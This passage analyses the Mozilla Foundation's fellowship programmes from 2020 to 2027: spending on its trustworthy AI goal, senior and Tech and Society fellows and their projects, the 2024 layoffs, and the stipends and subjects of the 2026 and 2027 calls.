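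The pandemic disrupted the end of the cohort's term. Fellows could no longer travel to conferences, and the Mozilla Foundation (2020) offered them an extension to the end of the year while it redesigned parts of its work. The foundation reported that it welcomed two new fellows in trustworthy AI late in 2020, along with ten in a new Tech and Society track. Around the end of the year it added two more to work on the economics of the web.

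### A larger share of less money

The spending figures cover fellowships and awards together. *Investment Impact Evaluation* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) gives the amount that supported the AI goal each year and its share of total spending, excluding projects connected to sponsorship. Dividing the amount by the share gives the approximate total for each year.

| Year | For the AI goal | Share | Implied total | Implied other spending |
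|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.45 million | 35% | $9.9 million | $6.4 million |
| 2020 | $4.48 million | 63% | $7.1 million | $2.6 million |
| 2021, probably part-year | $1.64 million | 66% | $2.5 million | $0.8 million |

The AI goal's share of spending rose from 35% in 2019 to 63% in 2020, mostly because other spending fell by about $3.8 million. Spending on the AI goal rose by about $1 million, or 30%. If other spending had stayed at its 2019 level, that increase would have raised the AI share to only about 41%.

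Byrd and Rankin published the figures on 4 October 2021, so the last row almost certainly covers less than a year, though they do not give a cut-off date. Even if it covers only the first six months, doubling it gives about $5 million, still well below the 2020 figure. Mozilla had paused most of its programmes by then, so the 66% is a poor guide to its normal priorities.

Byrd and Rankin assigned each programme one primary issue, and by this stricter count trustworthy AI received 21% of the money in 2020, up from nothing in 2015. The 63% includes any project that advanced the AI goal in some way, while the 21% includes only those whose main issue was trustworthy AI, so the 21% is the better measure of how much work was mainly about AI. A study of online advertising, for instance, could support the goal while its primary issue was privacy. The stricter count also excludes Mozilla Open Source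 Support, a programme for open source technologists. The 63% is close to the 60% Mozilla had planned for its movement building as a whole.

In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation referred to "five years and $75 million of trustworthy AI grantmaking". The three sums in the table total $9.6 million. The later figure probably includes much besides the kinds of fellowships and awards that Byrd and Rankin counted, although an enormous rise in spending after 2021 could also explain the difference.

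None of these figures measures results. Byrd and Rankin concluded that Mozilla was choosing projects that advanced its goal, but that it was too soon to tell how. Staff found the goal useful for planning. One said it gave them a better idea of what would interest Mozilla six months or a year ahead.

### The pause and a new kind of recruitment

Mozilla paused most of its fellowship and award programmes in November 2020, when it commissioned the evaluation. Elmasu explained for the Mozilla Foundation that she had expected it to take a couple of months, but it took nearly a year. Existing fellows kept working. In the spring of 2021, Sylvie Delacroix published a paper on originality in computing, and Julia Reinhardt joined a panel on large technology companies and the German elections (Mozilla Foundation, 2021).

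The programme restarted with senior fellows. In 2021, the Mozilla Foundation invited applications from experts on bias, poor transparency and data governance, the three obstacles to trustworthy AI it wanted to tackle. To make selection more open, Mozilla published a job description for the role for the first time, which current and former fellows helped write. Applicants could propose the length of their fellowship, and the new fellows would work together as a cohort.

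Six Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI began in March 2022, for terms of up to two years. The Mozilla Foundation introduced them as follows:

- Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist in Ireland, to audit the datasets used to train AI
- Amber Sinha, of India's Centre for Internet and Society, to propose rules for AI transparency
- Apryl Williams, of the University of Michigan, to study racial bias in dating apps
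- Bogdana Rakova, an engineer in the United States, to develop fairer agreements between people and technology companies
- Lori Regattieri, a Brazilian campaigner and researcher, to examine AI and climate justice
- Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan civic technology group Pollicy, to advise organisations on sharing and managing data

Brandi Geurkink joined as a Senior Fellow in Policy at the same time. She had been a campaign manager at Mozilla, where she created YouTube Regrets, an investigation that used volunteers' reports to study YouTube's recommendations.

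Mozilla then recruited five Senior Tech Policy Fellows. The posts were fully remote, and the Mozilla Foundation asked for expertise in Africa, Brazil, the European Union or the United States. Jasmine McNealy would study the effects of AI on rural America, Julia Keserű would study bodily integrity as a principle for regulating technology, and Kristophina Shilongo would study African data policy. Lucy Purdon would work on online advertising, and Tarcizio Silva, who had already been a Tech and Society fellow, would work on AI and racial justice in Brazil.

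The Mozilla Foundation (2022) dated its announcement of the five "Monday, January 9, 2022", but that day was a Sunday. The right year is 2023, when 9 January was a Monday. The announcement also describes the AI fellows as already a year into their work, and a Mozilla Foundation newsletter welcomed the five alongside an article about the 8 January 2023 riots in Brazil.

The clearest pay figures come from a later round. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* guide for applicants, a full-time fellow received $100,000 a year, plus personal supplements and project funding. Fellows could work full-time or half-time for 12 to 24 months, so the basic stipend ranged from $50,000 for one year half-time to $200,000 for two years full-time. *Mozilla Senior Fellowship Program 2024 ($100,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2024) gives the same annual sum for the call that closed in April 2024. The 2022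 and 2023 cohorts may have had different terms. Mozilla's advertisement for another senior post, *Senior Computer Science Fellow*, offered only a "competitive stipend".

Seven of the twelve new fellows, counting Sinha and Geurkink, worked mainly on law or policy. Their work fit the fourth outcome in the theory of change much better than the two about products and consumers.

### Audits, advertising and other projects

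Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, was already known for her work on bias in computer vision when she joined Mozilla. In November 2020, the University of Guelph's *CARE-AI Seminar Series* (2020) described her as an incoming Mozilla fellow interested in algorithmic auditing, which means checking how an automated system behaves and whom it harms. At Mozilla she led the Open Source Audit Tooling project, on the tools auditors need.

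The fellowship's contribution is hard to separate from the rest of Raji's work. The Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* directory credits the fellowship with supporting her part in a bug bounty project, which offers rewards to people who find flaws. But that project belonged to the Algorithmic Justice League, where Raji held a separate fellowship from October 2020 to September 2021. The dates of her Mozilla fellowship are also uncertain, since her CV gives 2021 to 2023 but the Mozilla Foundation (2022) called her an alumna in May 2022. The audit tooling project, rather than her earlier findings on facial recognition, is the clearest product of Mozilla's support. Raji has since continued to study auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, and has become an academic fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

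Birhane examined the contents of the image and text collections that developers use to train many AI models, and how curators should manage them. These collections are so large that nobody has looked through them, and automatic filters leave racist and misogynist labels in place. According to the Mozilla Foundation, she also planned to audit the algorithms that platforms such as Twitter use to crop people's pictures.

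In its September 2023 review of the senior fellows, the Mozilla Foundation reported Birhane's finding that hateful content grew disproportionately as datasets got bigger. Some people in AI had argued that very large datasets would drown out their worst material. New Scientist covered the work. The finding was timely because ChatGPT and similar systems had come into wide use during the fellowship, and their developers were relying on ever larger collections of data. The review has no results from the image-cropping audits.

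Purdon studied how online advertising affects women. In a March 2023 essay, she drew on Mozilla's buyers' guide, *Privacy Not Included*, to argue that apps and devices for women's health gave women useful information but often had weak privacy protections and shared data with other companies. In her main study, published that October, she concluded that the British online advertising industry was harming women's reproductive rights, and called for reform, according to the Mozilla Foundation. She also worked on two EU laws, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act had become law in 2022, before her fellowship started, so she could hope to affect only how the authorities applied it.

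Sinha's idea came from administrative law, which can require a public body to record its reasons for a decision so that others can review them. He argued that the same standard should apply when a machine makes the decision, even if nobody can fully explain how the model works. By February 2024 he had extended the argument to private companies in a series of articles for Mozilla. Rakova turned her plan for computer-readable terms of service into a broader framework called Terms-we-Serve-with, and advised startups building chatbots for health care and gender equity.

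Iyer planned a handbook on data stewardship, but her project changed, and the directory lists her subject as redress for online violence against women in Africa and her term as 2022 only. Williams was already writing her book on dating apps when Mozilla chose her, and the fellowship helped her finish and publicise it. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Regattieri later received one of its first alumni grants, for a gathering in the Amazon. Geurkink campaigned as a fellow for researchers' access to data from the large platforms, and in 2024 became the first executive director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research.

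## Tech and Society Fellows, the 2024 cuts and the 2026 programme

Mozilla and the Ford Foundation launched the Tech and Society track in October 2020. It came much closer than the Open Web placements to meeting Ford's original aim of reaching groups with no connection to technology. The fellowship continued through the staff cuts of 2024 with the track's second cohort, and Mozilla then redesigned the programme for 2026.

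### Ten technologists in six countries

The first ten Tech and Society fellows worked with organisations in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Lebanon, India and Jordan. The hosts listed in the Mozilla Foundation's *2020-2022 Cohort* included a women's justice group in Mexico City, the Katiba Institute in Nairobi and FASE, a 60-year-old community organising group in Brazil. Mozilla wanted the fellows to act as strategists who would help a host see where technology affected its work and decide what to do about it, whether or not that involved writing software.

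The assignments varied widely in scale. Shemeer Babu went to the Mahila SEWA Trust in India to plan how its 1.7 million members could use digital finance and training, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Reem Almasri was to write a curriculum for Arab journalists on who owns and governs the internet. Jessica Chemali worked at Legal Agenda on making Lebanon's public institutions more transparent. She was also its deputy executive director, so she was not the isolated outsider that Mozilla had worried about in 2015.

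Some fellows produced work outside their host organisations. Alex Argüelles founded comun.al, a "digital resilience lab" where activists share tools and resources. Tarcizio Silva, who later became a senior fellow, published *Racismo Algorítmico*, a book on AI and discrimination, in 2022. He prefers the term "algorithmic racism" to "algorithmic bias" because he thinks the problem includes society's heavy reliance on the technology as well as faults in the data.

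### Disinformation in Kenya

Odanga Madung, a data journalist in Nairobi, heard about Mozilla from Berhan Taye, a 2016 Open Web Fellow. Mozilla turned him down in 2019 and accepted him in 2020, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellow Odanga Madung*. His host was the Poverty Eradication Network, which encourages Kenyans to take part in local government. He was originally meant to help civil society groups find and use data in their advocacy.

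He became known for a different project, an investigation with Brian Obilo, the security engineer at the Katiba Institute, into how people were using Twitter to manipulate Kenyan politics. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla News Byte* (2021) reported that they found at least 11 disinformation campaigns, involving 3,700 accounts and more than 23,000 tweets. Eight of the campaigns trended on Twitter. The campaigns targeted journalists and judges, among others, and their organisers paid influencers to spread false claims and harassment. Some participating accounts had Twitter's blue verification badge.

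Twitter responded by removing 100 accounts, less than 3% of those the two men had identified. Few fellowship projects have such a direct result. Still, it is hard to tell from the investigation whether the placements worked as Mozilla intended. Madung said his host's interest in civic life informed his research, but the findings were mainly useful to the public and to people putting pressure on Twitter. An independent fellow could have done much the same work, although the track did bring together a journalist and a security engineer in the same city.

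### What Mozilla learned from the first cohort

Mozilla began publishing lessons in 2022, while the fellows were still at work. It concluded that the ten or twelve months of its earlier fellowships would have been too short, because fellows needed more time to build a relationship with a host before they could be useful as strategists (Mozilla Foundation's *3 Things We've Learned About Unpacking Silos*). The 2021 evaluation had suggested the same.

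After the cohort finished in late 2022, an outside firm, Maendeleo, evaluated the track. In November 2023 the Mozilla Foundation published *Mozilla Fellowships in the Global South*, in which two Mozilla programme officers, Amy Schapiro Raikar and Roselyn Odoyo, summarised what they had learned. Mozilla had set out to create a "third space" between civil society and technology, but found that local movements had already made one and concluded that it would do better to support them.

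The other lessons were more practical. Some hosts needed basic technical infrastructure before they could do much with a strategist. Mozilla had provided some translation and interpretation, but language was still a barrier with several hosts in Latin America and Africa. Economic and political trouble in countries such as Lebanon and Mexico forced Mozilla to change how it paid fellows and hosts.

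Mozilla also admitted that some fellows and hosts had struggled to work together, and promised better matching and clearer expectations. Ford had seen this problem after the first Open Web cohort, and Simply Secure found it again in 2021. By 2023 it was fairly clear that a few meetings at the start would not solve it, especially in organisations that had never employed a technologist.

### The second cohort

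Mozilla opened applications for a second cohort in December 2023. The fellowship was full-time and remote, and this time it would last 18 months to two years. Applicants needed three to five years' experience in technology and the right to live or work in the host's country or region. They also had to speak English, although Mozilla encouraged them to use translation services and said it would not judge their writing. The Mozilla Foundation's *Call for Proposals* asked each applicant to suggest a host and describe a personal project that would take up part of the fellowship. Ford's staff helped review the applications.

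Letting applicants suggest a host was a sensible response to the matching problem. The personal project addressed another old complaint by protecting some time for the fellow's own work.

The Mozilla Foundation had offered eleven possible hosts for up to ten fellows. Only the Centre for Budget and Governance Accountability, an Indian think tank, did not receive one. None of the 2020 hosts returned. The Mozilla Foundation introduced the cohort as follows:

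| Fellow | Fellow's listed country | Host organisation | Host's main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiane Neves Barros | Brazil | data_labe | Data about favelas and poor suburbs |
| Virginia Brussa | Argentina | GIRE | Reproductive rights in Mexico |
| Marcelle Chagas | Brazil | Peregum | Racism and the rights of Black Brazilians |
| Angela Chukunzira | Kenya | Siasa Place | Civic education in Kenya |
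| Priya Goswami | Hong Kong | SOPPECOM | Natural resources in rural India |
| Sarra Hannachi | Tunisia | Tunisian Forum for Economic and Social Rights | Economic and social rights |
| Khaled Koubaa | United States | L'Art Rue | Art and culture in Tunisia |
| Eduard Martín-Borregón | Mexico | Documenta | Injustice in the Mexican legal system |
| Nada Kabbary Mousa | Egypt and United Kingdom | Arab Reform Initiative | Democratic change in Arab countries |
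| Aziz Tworo | Uganda | Coalition for Grassroots Human Rights Defenders | Protecting activists in Kenya |

These hosts fit Ford's original aim better than those of any Open Web cohort, since only data_labe focused on data or technology. Mozilla described the fellows as working with hosts in their home countries, but it listed at least four of them in a different country from their host. Remote work made this possible, but it probably made it harder for fellows to learn how a small local organisation operated.

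### The cuts of 2024

Mozilla had planned for the new fellows to start by August 2024. On 30 October Nabiha Syed, the foundation's executive director, told staff that its advocacy and global programs divisions would no longer exist. TechCrunch reported on 5 November that the foundation was laying off 30% of its employees. Global programs had overseen the fellowship, and its head, J. Bob Alotta, had responded to the 2021 evaluation.

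Mozilla said it was reorganising its teams to be more agile and have more impact, and that greater focus meant ending some of its older work. After reports that it had abandoned advocacy, a spokesperson said advocacy was still an essential tool and that Mozilla was changing how it did the work, not stopping. Mozilla has kept campaigning. In June 2026 the Mozilla Foundation's *People-powered action* invited the public to oppose the EU's "Chat Control" proposal, which would make companies scan private messages, and to demand that large platforms publish lists of their most viewed content. Still, it is hard to see how the foundation could have closed the division without reducing its advocacy.

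The fellowship fared better than Mozilla's other grants. By August 2025 the Mozilla Foundation listed the Senior fellowship and the Tech and Society fellowship as current and six other programmes as past, including the Data Futures Lab, the Creative Media Awards and the Mozilla Technology Fund, which had supported open source work on AI.

On 5 December 2024, five weeks after Syed's message, Lindsey Dodson explained in the Mozilla Foundation's *Build in the Open* how Mozilla might "strengthen and streamline" the fellowship. She did not mention the layoffs. She asked how to give fellows deeper technical expertise, how to find promising people earlier, and how to help them become influential in the technology industry and beyond. Mozilla wanted fellows who could redesign technology as well as criticise it. This was a change from the senior fellows of 2022 and 2023, most of whom had worked on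 law or policy.

Dodson also wrote that new fellows would arrive in January 2025. The Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* later listed eleven 2025 fellows. Ten were the Tech and Society fellows from the table above, and the eleventh was Kristophina Shilongo, whom Mozilla had appointed as a Senior Tech Policy Fellow two years earlier. An earlier version of the list, in the foundation's *People-powered action*, also named Christo Buschek, from Austria. The January arrivals may therefore have been mostly the Tech and Society cohort under a new name. Because most of the "2025 Fellows" had applied before the cuts, they are poor evidence of how Mozilla chose fellows afterwards.

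### The 2026 programme

The first full call after the cuts opened on 9 November 2025. The Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* describes plans for up to ten 12-month fellowships on two tracks.

Embedded fellows would receive a $75,000 stipend and $25,000 for their project. Mozilla wanted people who had already built something or done important research in their own region but were not yet widely known. Independent fellows would receive a $100,000 stipend and the same project budget. These posts were for established innovators who could choose their own work, much like the senior fellowships.

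Mozilla suggested six subjects:

- Privacy, including better encryption and security tools
- Auditing AI systems, through technical tools, benchmarks, policy or community campaigns
- Climate justice, including the environmental cost of technology
- Protecting creators, through systems for consent, credit and payment
- Democratising data, for instance with community-owned datasets and small language models
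- Open internet infrastructure, such as protocols and decentralised systems

It would also consider projects on other subjects. AI auditing was only one of the six subjects, although AI was also part of the work on data. The call did not use the phrase "trustworthy AI".

#### Seven hosts

Each of the seven host organisations had a particular problem for a fellow to work on.

| Host organisation | Problem | Where the fellow could live |
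|---|---|---|
| Arab Reform Initiative | Who owns and profits from surveillance systems in the Middle East and North Africa | The EU or the region |
| Baraza Media Lab | How AI affects African journalism and storytelling | Kenya |
| Bellingcat | Security risks in the tools that open source investigators use | The EU, UK, US, Kenya or South Africa |
| Instituto Fogo Cruzado | Automated tracking of police violence, to expand from 4 to 27 Brazilian state capitals | Brazil |
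| Open Supply Hub | Data tools for grassroots trade unions | The Middle East and North Africa, Kenya, South Africa, the UK or the EU |
| SMEX | Who controls digital infrastructure in West Asia and North Africa | The UK, the EU or the region |
| Unitary Foundation | Open source tools for quantum computing | The US, EU, UK, Kenya or South Africa |

The Arab Reform Initiative was the only returning host from the previous cohort. Several of the new hosts already knew a good deal about technology. SMEX campaigns for digital rights, Bellingcat investigates using online evidence, and the Unitary Foundation works to develop quantum technology. Mozilla had partly returned to the kind of host it used in 2015. Such organisations can supervise a technologist more easily, though they have less need of one. Embedded fellows could no longer live in India, which had a host in both Tech and Society cohorts.

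Applicants for the embedded track had to propose a project that addressed the host's problem, then refine it with the host in the first weeks. This requirement was more specific than the earlier arrangements and might prevent some of the usual confusion about a fellow's role. It was also necessary because Mozilla had returned to the 12-month term that it had judged too short in 2022. A fellow who arrives with a defined task can start sooner, though that will not help much if the host turns out to need something different.

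The terms also gave fellows ownership of what they made, which settled a question from the 2021 evaluation about who owned a fellow's code. The old rule on open licences still applied. The call did not specify who would maintain the work after a fellow left.

#### Nomination and selection

Anyone could nominate themselves or someone else until 30 January 2026. Mozilla then contacted eligible nominees about a letter of intent and a full application. Self-nomination mattered because evaluators had heard complaints of favouritism in 2021, and relying on recommendations would have favoured people who already knew Mozilla's network.

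Mozilla assessed candidates on five criteria:

- Fit: whether their experience matched the track
- Project: whether the idea was compelling and feasible within 12 months
- Values: whether they approached technology with care for people
- Impact: whether the work would serve communities and help others build on it
- Leadership: whether they were likely to influence the field

The older list of six criteria included collaboration, initiative and communication. The new list put more weight on the project, which slightly blurred Mozilla's distinction between fellowships and awards. Technical skill was still not a separate criterion, even after the December 2024 post, but Mozilla asked for "demonstrated technical excellence" on the embedded track and "exceptional technical ability" on the independent one.

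### Pay in 2015 and 2026

The first Open Web Fellows received a base stipend of $6,000 a month. The 2026 stipends come to $6,250 a month for embedded fellows and $8,333 for independent ones. But US consumer prices rose by about 36% between June 2015 and September 2025, shortly before the call opened.

| Fellow | Stipend | Months | Per month | Per month in 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Web, 2015 | $60,000 | 10 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
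| Embedded, 2026 | $75,000 | 12 | $6,250 | About $4,600 |
| Independent, 2026 | $100,000 | 12 | $8,333 | About $6,100 |

The fellows of 2015 were all embedded, so the embedded track is the closer comparison. Base pay on that track rose 4% before inflation but fell about 23% after it. An independent fellow, who is supposed to be an established leader in the field, earns about what an Open Web Fellow did.

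Supplements widen the difference. In 2015 they could bring the total to about $100,000 for ten months. Mozilla described the 2026 embedded package as a "$100,000 total investment", all of which is stipend and project budget. The Mozilla Foundation had offered senior fellows personal supplements on top of the same $100,000 stipend that independent fellows now receive. Both new stipends are also below the average of $117,000 in stipend and supplements that fellows finishing in 2019 received, even before adjusting for inflation.

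Each 2026 fellow has $25,000 to spend on a project, much more than the 2015 research and equipment allowance of at most $3,500. Because the stipend is the same everywhere, it buys much more in Nairobi than in London. Fellows with children in expensive cities have lost the most from the change.

The programme also costs much less than it did at its height. If each of the seven hosts took one fellow and Mozilla filled the other three places with independent fellows, the ten would cost $1.075 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for the 25 fellows of 2018–19.

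### The 2026 cohort and the next call

The fellowship was due to start on 18 May 2026, according to Opportunities for Youth (2025). Mozilla later said it would announce the appointments in June, and its page for the call still listed June as the announcement date on 3 August.

By then the fellowship had moved to the foundation's Imagination and Strategic Growth team, according to a Mozilla job advertisement on Teal, a careers site. The team treats imagination as "a core institutional capability for technology development". It also runs Creative Futures, the foundation's creative research programme. The advertisement describes fellows as people who carry imaginative ideas into institutions, movements, politics and the media.

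In its next call, Mozilla plans to appoint ten fellows for 2027–28 and wants ideas that are "too early, too unexpected, or too ambitious for anyone else to fund", as quoted in Opportunities For Africans' *The Mozilla Foundation's Fellowship 2027/2028 for innovators worldwide ($125,000 in funding)* (2026). Both tracks remain, and each fellow can receive up to $125,000. Letters of intent are due by 17 December 2026. Mozilla will then invite a small number of applicants to submit full applications by 12 March 2027, and the fellowship will run for 12 months from 1 June.

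The subjects have changed almost completely in a year. They now include neurotechnology, biotechnology and physical AI; computing power, energy and quantum technology; business models for a web full of AI agents; and publicly owned or nationally controlled AI. One theme, "Raising p(bloom)", is apparently a play on "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Auditing remains, as part of a theme on shared security and audit infrastructure for small organisations. Mozilla has reserved one place for creative advocacy and will also consider "wildcards".

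Many of these fields are expensive, and $25,000 would not buy much hardware or laboratory time. Mozilla may be able to pay for an early design, a software prototype or a year of someone's time, but a fellow with a serious plan for energy or biotechnology would need another funder almost immediately.
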